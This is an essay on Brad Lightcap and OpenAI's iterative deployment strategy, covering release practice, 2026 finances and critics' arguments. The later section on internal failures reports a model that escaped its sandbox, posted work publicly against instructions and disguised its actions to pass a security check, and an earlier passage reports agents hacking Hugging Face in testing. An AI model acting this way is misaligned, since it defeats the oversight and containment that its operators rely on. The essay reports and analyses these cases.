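# Brad Lightcap on iterative deployment as a safety strategy and a business model

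## Who is Brad Lightcap, and what is iterative deployment?

Brad Lightcap is a business executive who spent eight years at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. He was its chief financial officer from 2018 to 2022 and its chief operating officer from 2022 until April 2026. Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for its practice of releasing successive AI systems to the public, learning from how people use them, and applying the lessons to both the current system and the next one. OpenAI presents the practice as a safety strategy, but it is also how the company learns what will sell. Lightcap, who ran sales, has spoken mostly about the commercial side.

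### From finance chief to "global deployment"

Lightcap came to OpenAI from start-up investing. The Milken Institute's *Brad Lightcap*, a speaker's biography that he supplied himself, lists finance and operations work at Dropbox, the file-storage company, and a post at Y Combinator Continuity, the start-up investor Y Combinator's fund for more mature companies. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, also worked at Y Combinator. In 2018 he needed someone to manage OpenAI's money and asked Lightcap to find a candidate. The Chinese journalist 王 (2026) retells the story from CNBC's reporting in *突发：OpenAI“1号商务员工”离职，或将创业*. OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory with 40 staff, no product and no clear source of income. Lightcap interviewed more than 20 people, but none wanted the job, so he took it himself.

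He then set up the company's first finance, legal, sales and partnership teams. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap takes on expanded role* (2025) reported that on 24 March 2025 OpenAI put him in charge of its business and day-to-day operations so that Altman could spend more time on research and products. According to NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI expands COO Brad Lightcap's job to include business oversight*, OpenAI called his new remit "global deployment", which covered strategy, partnerships and infrastructure.

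Lightcap, a former finance chief, talks about how to release AI because his role, as he said on OpenAI's own podcast in July 2025, "boils down mostly to what we call deployment". He described OpenAI as a research and deployment company, which builds AI and then has to get it into people's hands and make it beneficial and safe for them. That description includes safety, but the work he then listed is customer research. He meets customers, partners and users, studies what they want from the products, and watches how their habits change as the technology changes. When the conversation turned to AI's effect on employment, he said his side of the company takes "a very product-led vantage point".

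In April 2026 Lightcap moved to a special projects role, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, took over most of his duties. He announced on 11 August 2026 that he was leaving. In *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, Forlini (2026) judged his departure the most significant of that year's many, because he had built so much of the corporate structure. She also thought he had possibly, perhaps probably, made good money from OpenAI's recent purchase of shares from its employees, though no figure is public. In his farewell post, quoted in The Next Web's *Brad Lightcap is leaving OpenAI after eight years to start something new*, he mentioned "a few important new things the world will need to get right" but did not name his new venture. No report naming it seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

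### One turn of the cycle

Before a new model reaches users, OpenAI's staff and invited outsiders run pre-deployment tests to check, for example, whether it can help with a cyberattack and how often it fails at ordinary work. OpenAI measures the most severe risks under a published set of rules, the Preparedness Framework, which also sets out the safeguards a model needs before release. A model can still do harm outside the company before it is released. In the summer of 2026, as Forlini notes, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during internal testing.

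OpenAI next releases the model as a limited preview to a small group, perhaps some developers or the subscribers to one plan, so that a fault reaches few people and the company can still change course easily. Early users' feedback is often about the model's quality and has little to do with danger. Several early testers of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, said publicly that they disliked it, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. One preferred a rival's model for coding but admired how OpenAI's model could operate a computer.

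Wider release follows, and its purpose is scale. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding even one case. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). If each held one conversation a day, the fault would appear about 100 times a day. Release therefore reveals rare faults that testing misses, but only by exposing people to them. The safety case depends on those faults being minor enough to tolerate and quick enough to fix.

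After releasing a model, OpenAI monitors it. The company can scan conversations for misuse, read complaints, and look at the usage signal, meaning what ratings, retention and patterns of use suggest about whether the model is good. These data measure satisfaction well but harm less well, because users may be delighted with a flattering or dangerous answer.

Correcting a problem can take minutes or months. OpenAI can rewrite the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, add a filter, block an account, retrain the model or restore the previous version. It can do this because customers use the model through OpenAI's own service. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download cannot recall them.

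The company then applies the lessons to the training, tests and safeguards of the next, more capable model, and the cycle repeats. How much carries over is uncertain. A company can watch what people ask a chatbot for years and learn only a little about an agent that can break into a server. Small steps between models help, because a model that differs little from its predecessor will probably fail in similar ways.

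Lightcap described one such turn on the podcast. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI sold access to its models through an API, a paid connection that lets developers build the models into their own software. It also offered a "playground", a page where visitors typed text and the model continued it. He recalled that people kept trying to trick the playground into talking to them. OpenAI saw that they wanted conversation, taught a model to follow instructions, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. This fits the definition of iterative deployment exactly, although OpenAI learned what people wanted rather than discovering a danger.

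### Staged release and software updates

Staged release is narrower than iterative deployment. A developer releases one system to progressively larger groups, or in progressively larger versions, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Staged release ends once everyone who is going to get the model has it, whereas iterative deployment continues from one model to the next with no final step. A company can do either without the other. It might release every new model to everyone at once and still learn from each launch, or it might release one model gradually and change nothing as a result. People who speak of gradual release, as Lightcap did in 2024, may mean either practice.

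The line between iterative deployment and ordinary software updating is harder to draw. Web companies have long released early versions and fixed them in use, and Y Combinator's motto, "Make something people want", reflects the same approach. But programmers write conventional software line by line and know what an update should do, whereas developers train a language model on vast amounts of text and find out afterwards what it can do, including things nobody asked for. Retraining the model to fix one problem may also change its behaviour in ways nobody checks for. And a new model may be able to do harm that its predecessor could not, while a new version of a spreadsheet program is not usually more dangerous than the last.

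Iterative deployment counts as a safety strategy only if the company learns about misuse and new abilities as well as bugs. If it learns only which features its customers like, it is updating software in the usual way.

### How each step can earn money

OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and charges developers for the API by usage. It also signs contracts with enterprise customers, organisations that buy AI tools for their staff or business processes. It has shown advertisements in ChatGPT since February 2026. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that in August the company put advertising on course for $1 billion a year, about a fiftieth of its annualised revenue.

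Internal testing earns no immediate revenue and can delay a launch, but it helps with sales later. A bank or hospital will want to know that a system is safe with its records before signing a contract, and Lightcap said on the podcast that OpenAI has to build the safeguards and compliance arrangements that let it serve all kinds of companies.

A company can make money from a model while it is still in preview. It can limit the preview to subscribers on a more expensive plan, or offer it to a large customer that wants to build on the model before its competitors do. A wider release then brings new subscribers, more API use and bigger enterprise contracts at the same time.

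Monitoring and correction make money less visibly. By mid-2025 Lightcap had expanded the team that takes products to market from about 50 people to more than 700, including, by 王's count, customer-success and developer-relations staff as well as salespeople. People in those jobs may hear about a fault and an unmet need in the same phone call. Fixing the fault keeps a subscriber who might have cancelled, or a developer who could have switched to a rival's API. Most of the time the repair that protects the user also keeps the customer, but the two goals conflict when people like the safer model less.

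The second half of 2026 suggests that the arrival of the next model matters most to OpenAI's finances. Revenue jumped in the third quarter, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed the recovery to competitive new models, steep price cuts and more work on agents. Revenue then went flat in the autumn, and Forlini cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Rivals were launching models and OpenAI was changing its prices over the same months, so neither report isolates the effect of a single release. Still, both suggest that income depends heavily on whether customers like the newest model.

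### OpenAI's finances in late 2026

OpenAI is a private company and does not publish full accounts. The best recent figures are those it gave investors on 10 November 2026, which leaked to the press. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) compares them with the results of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival.

| | OpenAI, second quarter | OpenAI, third quarter | Anthropic, third quarter |
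|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 18% | almost 50% | about 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% | 15% |

A margin of −109% means OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before. The Chinese finance site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) explains that this figure leaves out pay in the form of shares, which came to $2.6 billion in the quarter. Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion, the figure Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The revenue comparison with Anthropic is rough, since Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

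凤凰网 reports that consumers and businesses each bring in about half of OpenAI's revenue. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said in November that business customers now account for most of it, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026).

OpenAI's investors most often hear about its annualised revenue, which is a recent period's income projected over a year. Forlini reports that it was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected. The measure is imprecise. Landymore describes it as income from active subscriptions plus a projection of how much customers will use the products, and OpenAI declined to tell *Fortune* how it calculates the figure. In September, OpenAI had given investors a figure $20 billion higher. Landymore writes that some observers saw the gap as an admission that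 AI companies' business models were less robust than their leaders had claimed, and it fed talk of a bubble.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, and a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it holds $130 billion. At that rate the money would last nearly three years, so the company's survival doesn't depend on the next launch, though its standing with investors may. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the start of December it had cut the target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had secured about $11 billion, according to *Financial Times* reporting relayed in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

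OpenAI has also put off listing its shares. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, saying that with "everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether they were easier to talk about than present concerns. Brockman has since said that OpenAI expects to be ready in 2027, and the *Financial Times* report puts the listing in the first half of that year. On 6 December 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that the company wants employees to focus on raising short-term revenue instead of adding users.

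## What has Lightcap said about gradual release?

Lightcap has talked about gradual release in press interviews, podcasts and conference appearances, mostly for business audiences. He discussed it most fully in a joint interview with Altman in April 2024, but it is uncertain which of them said the most important lines.

### Two accounts from late 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. That October, Lightcap discussed it on stage in Nashville with Gadi Shamia of Replicant, which sells AI for call centres. According to Replicant's *Dialed In* (2023), he said OpenAI had spent several months making sure GPT-4 was safe to use.

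He also explained how OpenAI teaches a model to follow guidelines. A newly trained model is more or less a blank slate, so OpenAI trains it again using a reward function, a rule for scoring behaviour that reinforces acceptable answers and discourages unacceptable ones. Experts from various fields help adjust the results so that the model respects users and stays civil. Staff also use sets of test questions to find gaps in the model's knowledge.

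This seems to be the most detailed account of safety work he has given in public, but it describes what OpenAI does before a release, not what it learns afterwards. The wording is Replicant's, not his. The account also doesn't separate safety from ordinary quality, since most of it is about whether answers are true and polite. It doesn't cover severe risks or who decided that several months were enough.

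According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*, Lightcap told CNBC in December 2023 that OpenAI's executives had spent an entire meeting in the weeks before the launch discussing whether to release the chatbot at all. People were "not 100% sure" that it was right or "something worth our time". The company was short of the chips that run its models, and it saw itself as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. Altman argued for "just trying it" because he thought there was something important and personal about exchanging text with a model.

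The doubts Lightcap listed were about scarce chips and what kind of company OpenAI was. He did not mention harm to the public, though some executives may also have worried about it. He told the story within weeks of the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, and it makes Altman's judgement look good. But it is consistent with what he later said about how the company works, which is that executives will spend two full meetings in a row on a decision if it matters enough.

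### The 20VC interview

Harry Stebbings interviewed Altman and Lightcap for 20VC, the podcast for investors that he hosts, in London, where OpenAI was holding a sales event for large companies. He published the episode, *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Brad Lightcap on The Future of Foundation Models*, on 14 April 2024. It was their first interview together.

In 20VC's *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*, Stebbings asked whether models improve steadily or in bursts. The answer was that progress feels "very punctuated" from outside, and that OpenAI had therefore done "a suboptimal job on one of our core beliefs", iterative deployment. OpenAI wanted to avoid the extreme case of building AGI (a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks) "in secret in a lab" for a couple of decades and then pushing a button, leaving the world to deal with it all at once. It was better to release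 a model and give people time to think about it, decide how to use it, and work out what limits society wanted. The main example was ChatGPT. OpenAI had talked about advanced AI for years, but the world took it seriously only after the company released a product.

Lightcap also said in the interview that OpenAI's staff had underestimated how far each release would "lurch forward" for everyone else, because they see the models improve little by little. He said they were now trying to make progress feel as smooth outside the company as it did inside.

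Neither man said how. Releasing more often is the obvious way, but it makes progress smoother, not slower. Suppose a model's ability grows by one unit a month. With yearly releases, the public gets a single jump of twelve units. With quarterly releases, it gets four jumps of three units and has the same model at the end of the year. Smaller jumps help people who need warning, but they do much less for a school or a regulator that needs several years to change its rules.

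### Who spoke the lines about the secret lab?

In the transcript, everything from "punctuated" to the pushed button appears under Lightcap's name. The speaker label changes to Altman mid-argument, at "And better than that". Some other speaker labels are plainly wrong. A compliment to "Brad's ability to see the whole picture" appears under Lightcap's own name, and some of Stebbings's questions appear under his guests' names.

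Altman probably spoke the whole passage. It reads as one train of thought, moving from how progress feels "externally" to how it feels internally. *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* reproduces an early 2023 interview in which he had already drawn the same contrast, preferring very gradual release to dropping a powerful AGI on the world "all at once". A few weeks after the 20VC episode, Fortune (2024) quoted him on what would happen "if we go build AGI in a basement". The wording of the passage also suggests Altman, though the sample is tiny. Lightcap often says "kind of", including six times in his next short answer, but the phrase does not occur in the lines about the lab.

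However, close colleagues pick up each other's phrases, and Lightcap may have begun a thought that Altman finished. Recall's *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap* (2024), a machine-generated summary, does not identify the speaker; it attributes the passage only to OpenAI. The passage can therefore be attributed only to the joint interview, and crediting it to Lightcap alone would be a guess.

It is much clearer that he agrees with the policy. Stebbings asked whether OpenAI could keep releasing imperfect products as it grew, given that Google's share price had fallen 8% after the launch of its chatbot Bard. Altman thought it could, provided it set expectations properly. Lightcap agreed and added, "we learn a lot also".

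### The Sora example

His example of that learning was Sora, OpenAI's video generator. He said OpenAI got an "incredible amount of feedback" from artists, the media and industry when it released Sora, and had started to work this into its research plans for video. In his account, OpenAI begins with low expectations and listens. By the time it has something to share, people should find it useful and familiar, almost as if OpenAI had built it for them. He thought the process was closer to joint development with the world than people realized.

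"Released" overstates what OpenAI had done with Sora by then. It had shown clips to the public in February 2024, but only outside safety testers and a selected group of artists, designers and film-makers could use the tool. Even in May, *Fortune* described it as not ready for the market, partly because it cost far more to run than a text model. So this was an early step of a staged release, and many of the people giving feedback had presumably only watched clips that OpenAI chose to show them. A film-maker in a preview can explain which controls a video tool lacks, but not how millions of strangers might misuse it. The preview also included safety testers, but Lightcap didn't mention them in his example.

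OpenAI opened Sora to paying subscribers in December 2024. In autumn 2025 it launched Sora 2 with a social app, shortly before Lightcap's interview in Fortune's *Bubbles have almost always preceded some important technological shift* (2025). Feedback from creative people may well have improved Sora, but OpenAI still cut it. Altman and Brockman explained why in 2026, in Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*.

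### What he told companies about adoption

Much of what Lightcap said to 20VC was about selling to large organisations. Their usual mistake, he thought, was to aim AI at one process and demand a measurable saving, such as a 20% cut in one part of the supply-chain budget. He was happy to help with that. But he said that people "criminally underrate" the return from simply giving staff access. Someone who used to spend two days on a task might now spend two minutes and do many other things with the time. No budget line would record the gain, even if it happened 10,000 times over. (Altman interrupted to joke that he understood none of the business vocabulary, so there is no doubt about who was speaking.)

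Small savings spread over a large workforce really are hard to measure, but this also means customers cannot check the benefit, and Lightcap was selling the subscriptions. He had little evidence either way, since OpenAI had launched ChatGPT's enterprise version only the previous autumn, and he put its time on the market at "virtually zero". His advice to customers resembles OpenAI's advice to society, which is to start using the technology widely and find out what it is good for along the way.

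Lightcap is quoted as saying, "Honestly, these models are not that good." He predicted that people's expectations would fall as they used current models, and that the models would then improve so quickly that expectations would have to catch up. The first part of that prediction supports gradual release, because using a flawed model corrects inflated expectations. But if the models improve that quickly, what people learn about their limits will soon be out of date, which is a problem for the strategy.

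He saw the same difficulty in his customers. Many companies assumed that GPT-4 was as good as models would ever get, because earlier technologies, such as smartphones and cloud computing, had changed little in their basic form after companies adopted them. Organisations with 100,000 or 200,000 employees wanted to move at OpenAI's speed but found it very hard. He called this the big question for the next few years. Yet when Stebbings asked what he had changed his mind about, he said large companies would adopt AI "way faster than people realize". Both may be true if companies can buy AI tools much faster than they can reorganise to use them.

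Lightcap and Altman both described customers who wanted OpenAI to release models sooner, and neither mentioned one who had asked for more time. Lightcap judged whether a start-up had a future by asking if a model 100 times better would excite it. He said the promising ones kept asking OpenAI when the next model would come out and whether they could try it first. Altman added that a company building an AI medical adviser had told him that morning how many people were dying for each day of delay. He called it "an effective pitch".

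Later in the interview, Altman said he and Lightcap agreed that research should drive the product and the product should drive sales, but feedback also had to travel the other way. He called users "the most important reward signal you can get" for whether a model is good. In machine learning, a reward signal is the score a system is trained to increase. Altman was using the term loosely, to mean that usefulness to people is what counts. Lightcap, sitting beside him, did not object, but the remark is Altman's and does not concern safety.

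### From October 2024 to April 2026

In October 2024 Lightcap spoke to David Faber of CNBC, soon after OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion and released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering (transcript in CNBC, 2024). He said the great AI products were "yet to be discovered". He said OpenAI was opening a New York office to be near its customers, because it learned about their problems by working closely with them. He also said OpenAI could predict, with some reliability, how much a model would improve as it got bigger.

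Together, these remarks make a decent argument for iterative deployment, although Lightcap did not present them as one. A company that can forecast how capable a model will be, but not what people will do with it, has to let people use it to find out. The remarks also make the "suboptimal job" of six months earlier harder to excuse, because a company that can see an improvement coming has some control over how suddenly it reaches the public. But a forecast of general ability does not cover every dangerous skill, and Lightcap did not discuss such skills. When Faber said he hoped OpenAI still thought sometimes about benefiting humanity, Lightcap replied "Very much so". Asked when AGI would arrive, he said he had sworn off predictions. Safety testing and the timing of releases did not come up.

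Altman has supported the story Lightcap told on OpenAI's podcast in July 2025, about people trying to chat in the API playground. Fast Company Middle East reports that Altman recalled OpenAI watching people use the playground and knowing that developers enjoyed talking to the model. Lightcap's story is tidier than the one from 2023, in which the executives were unsure whether a chatbot was worth their time. The two are compatible, because OpenAI could have noticed that people wanted to chat without guessing how many. Lightcap said on the podcast that the result "very much surprised us", according to a transcript on the forum LessWrong.

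GPT-5 came out in August 2025. In an interview about it, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap*, Kantrowitz (2025) asked Lightcap whether the model was an exponential or an incremental advance. Stebbings had asked him a similar question, and the size of each step matters a great deal to a policy of gradual release. Lightcap said it was "hard to measure it that way", because a model could now improve in speed, accuracy, use of tools and other ways. He preferred to begin with convenience. Users had found it confusing to choose between models, so GPT-5 automatically adjusted how long it thought.

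He also argued that GPT-5 removed the trade-off between cost and ability that had led companies to put off upgrading, according to TBPN Digest's *Brad Lightcap on GPT-5's cross-industry impact, productivity gains, and OpenAI's enterprise adoption* (2025). GPT-5 was faster and more capable than o3, an earlier reasoning model, and OpenAI charged no more for it. At the time, OpenAI was also offering ChatGPT to American government agencies for $1 a year. Lightcap expected better value to bring in more customers, a weaker claim than that demand grows faster than prices fall.

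Lightcap mentioned releases again that December. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*, reported that he promised "a really exciting series of things that we release" during OpenAI's "code red" over competition. In April 2026, the month he gave up the job of chief operating officer, he spoke for 50 minutes on Uncapped, a podcast for investors. The chapters of the episode, *Brad Lightcap from OpenAI* (Uncapped, 2026), cover coding tools, start-up investment and working with Altman, among other things. None is about safety or the timing of releases, though he may have mentioned either in passing.

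### Sorting the remarks

The table groups Lightcap's main remarks by the kind of benefit he attributes to release or to the work around it. "Social adaptation" means giving people and institutions time to adjust.

| Remark | Date | Main subject | How well attested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of safety work on GPT-4 | October 2023 | Safety | Thin: Replicant's paraphrase |
| Executives' debate over ChatGPT | December 2023 | Product learning | Fair: his words to CNBC, relayed by OODA Loop |
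| No AGI "in secret in a lab" | April 2024 | Social adaptation | Words good, speaker uncertain |
| Contact with models corrects expectations | April 2024 | Social adaptation | Fair: rests on the 20VC speaker names |
| Sora feedback entered research plans | April 2024 | Product learning | Good |
| Broad access pays before anyone can measure it | April 2024 | Revenue | Good |
| AI products "yet to be discovered" | October 2024 | Product learning | Good: CNBC transcript |
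| Playground users led OpenAI to ChatGPT | July 2025 | Product learning | Good: Altman recalls the same |
| AI should "be safe for people" | July 2025 | Safety | Good, but a single phrase |
| GPT-5's price removes a reason to wait | August 2025 | Revenue | Thin: third-party digest |

Lightcap's best-documented remarks on gradual release are about products and sales. Of his two remarks on safety, one is a paraphrase and the other is a passing phrase, and neither describes OpenAI discovering a danger because it had released something. Such discoveries are central to the company's official case. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

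The imbalance arose partly because investors, customers and business journalists asked Lightcap about revenue, chips and Apple, and he answered their questions. Colleagues were responsible for safety, and he may have left the subject to them. But when Stebbings asked him directly about the risks of releasing imperfect products, he chose to talk about what film-makers wanted from Sora.

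## How does his account compare with OpenAI's published reasoning?

OpenAI made its fullest case for iterative deployment in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. Lightcap and the company agree on the policy but justify it differently. OpenAI's justification depends on an assumption about how AI improves, which Lightcap's remarks partly undercut.

### OpenAI's argument, step by step

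OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, when systems good only for toy problems would suddenly become able to change the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. Its case for release follows from that change of view, and runs roughly like this:

1. AI improves in steps small enough that each system resembles the one before it.
2. What a company learns from one system therefore helps it make the next one safe.
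3. Some threats and failures appear only in real use, and neither theory nor laboratory tests will find them all.
4. Releasing systems as they improve gives society time to adapt and brings people the benefits.
5. The harm done along the way is small enough, or repairable enough, to be worth the lessons.

OpenAI concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Its argument depends on the point about tolerable harm, though it does not state that point outright. The company also accepts that a future model's risks may outweigh its benefits. In that case, it might test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself.

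The idea predates the post. OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 and reported about two years later that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. It also reported that misuse had often taken different forms from those it feared most. In 2023 Altman argued for a gradual transition to AGI, both in interviews and in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. *Planning for AGI and beyond* also called for independent audits before new releases and public standards for when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model. The 2025 post mentions outside testers but not independent audits.

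### What would break the argument

Abrupt progress would make each system a poorer guide to the next. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He thinks iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would be that similar. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, lists five OpenAI releases, from GPT-3 to the research tool Deep Research, that could already plausibly count as jumps.

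Even smooth progress can have abrupt effects. Suppose a computer break-in takes 20 steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about 1% of attempts. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in 36%, and one that does so 99% of the time will succeed in 82%. Someone who had studied only the first model would have concluded that such attacks nearly always fail.

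In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the systems of the next few years will probably bring jumps in ability at least as big as those since 2023. He does not predict a single leap to AGI. Fast progress may still be continuous, but lessons from deployment would go out of date sooner.

Irreversible harm is a separate problem, because a company can learn from a mistake only if it gets another try. In 2025, OpenAI could restore an older version of ChatGPT when an update proved too flattering, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it has been released. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now because a company can test a model "while still being able to turn the damn thing off". He adds that the method works only if the company uses it partly to find out when to stop.

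A model may also behave differently once it is more capable. OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". Pachocki goes further, saying that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how a model will generalize from its training to unfamiliar situations. Its main check, reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, is becoming less reliable. A clean record among released models is therefore weak evidence about a much stronger one. OpenAI responds by stacking several safeguards, so that all of them would have to fail at once to cause harm. Mowshowitz thinks they might, since the skills that get a model past one safeguard mostly get it past the others.

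He also objects that, even if progress is smooth, a release that speeds up the whole industry uses up some of the time it gives society to adapt. In his view, ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a rush of interest in AI and spending on it, and brought OpenAI capital.

### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

OpenAI's example of its older thinking is GPT-2, a model it trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications" and releasing a much smaller version as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Nolan recounts that a few news outlets got a demonstration, while many academics called the danger overblown and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released a partial version and, months afterwards, the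 whole model.

In 2025 OpenAI presented its cautious release of GPT-2 as the kind of caution that makes sense if AGI will arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, who took part in the GPT-2 discussions and later headed OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote on X that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden AGI. He said the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step.

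Brundage has the stronger argument. OpenAI's stated reason for caution in 2019 was misuse, which can happen however AGI arrives. Anyone who believes in learning from deployment should release a poorly understood model in stages. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that does not show the caution was a mistake, because OpenAI was using the stages to find out whether the model was harmful.

His larger worry was that the post made concerns look alarmist, so that people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to justify a delay. Such evidence is especially hard to produce before a release if, as OpenAI argues, some dangers appear only in real use. A company that believes this and still requires the evidence before it delays will nearly always find a reason to go ahead.

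Other critics have made similar complaints. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, likens OpenAI's appeals to uncertainty to old tobacco and oil advertisements. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander had already compared the company to an oil firm that promises to change once climate change becomes a crisis. He feared that OpenAI would wait for a final proof that never comes.

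Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI during the GPT-2 release and later co-founded Anthropic, offers some support for the other side. In 2024 remarks quoted by Simon Willison, he warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy now, since it is hard to know when they will arrive or how severe they will be. But he was thinking mainly of governments, which seldom give up powers once they have them, whereas a company that delays its own product can reverse that decision a month later.

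### The changed wording

OpenAI seems to have softened the passage about GPT-2 soon after publishing it. Mowshowitz's copy differs from the present page in three places.

| Subject | Mowshowitz's copy | Present page |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of caution | "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" | "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" |
| What caution achieves | No benefit mentioned | It is where "safety lessons come from" |
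| GPT-2 | "we didn't release the model" | "we initially didn't release the model" |

Nolan quoted the present wording on 7 March 2025. If Mowshowitz's version came first, OpenAI changed the wording within the first week of March. The page carries no notice of an edit, so this order is inferred from which version is still on the page. The reason for the change is also uncertain. OpenAI revised terms that nobody was arguing about, such as the principle of "shared responsibility", which became "community effort". This suggests a general revision and not just a reply to Brundage.

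The word "initially" corrects an error, since OpenAI did eventually release GPT-2. OpenAI also gives caution some credit in the new text, but still attributes that caution to a belief in sudden AGI, the claim Brundage denied.

### Failures found inside the company

OpenAI's most detailed recent example of learning from deployment involves a model that the public could not use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a system that OpenAI trained to work alone for very long periods. A limited group inside the company used it under monitoring. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. It once escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted its work on a public website against instructions. In another task, it disguised what it was doing to get past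 a security check. Each action could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not, and OpenAI's existing tests had missed the problem.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. Then it replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. It gave no percentages, and a replay cannot reproduce the original conditions exactly. The company restored limited internal access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

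This is good evidence that use reveals failures which tests miss, but it is not evidence for public release. Although OpenAI calls the episode iterative deployment, it was closer to a late round of pre-deployment testing. The faults were common enough for a small group to notice, so finding them did not require releasing the model to millions of people, which would have been more dangerous. A wider release might still expose rarer faults and forms of misuse that employees would not think of, and an internal trial does nothing to help society adapt. The case therefore supports limited trials before release, but does not show how much more a company learns from releasing a model to the public.

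Even a limited trial can have permanent effects. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post but could not take back its content, because other people had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries in the same programming contest cited the post, including one by an Anthropic model. The post described a better way to train a small language model, so no harm followed.

### What the Preparedness Framework requires

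OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open up new ones. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. According to The Decoder, the 2025 update added published reports on how well the safeguards work.

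*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI may loosen these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

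The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because once one unprotected model is available, OpenAI and every later developer can argue that another adds little risk. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, read the clause as permitting even a "critical risk" release, whereas the company had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The comparison is not exact, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, but that limit did not depend on what competitors did.

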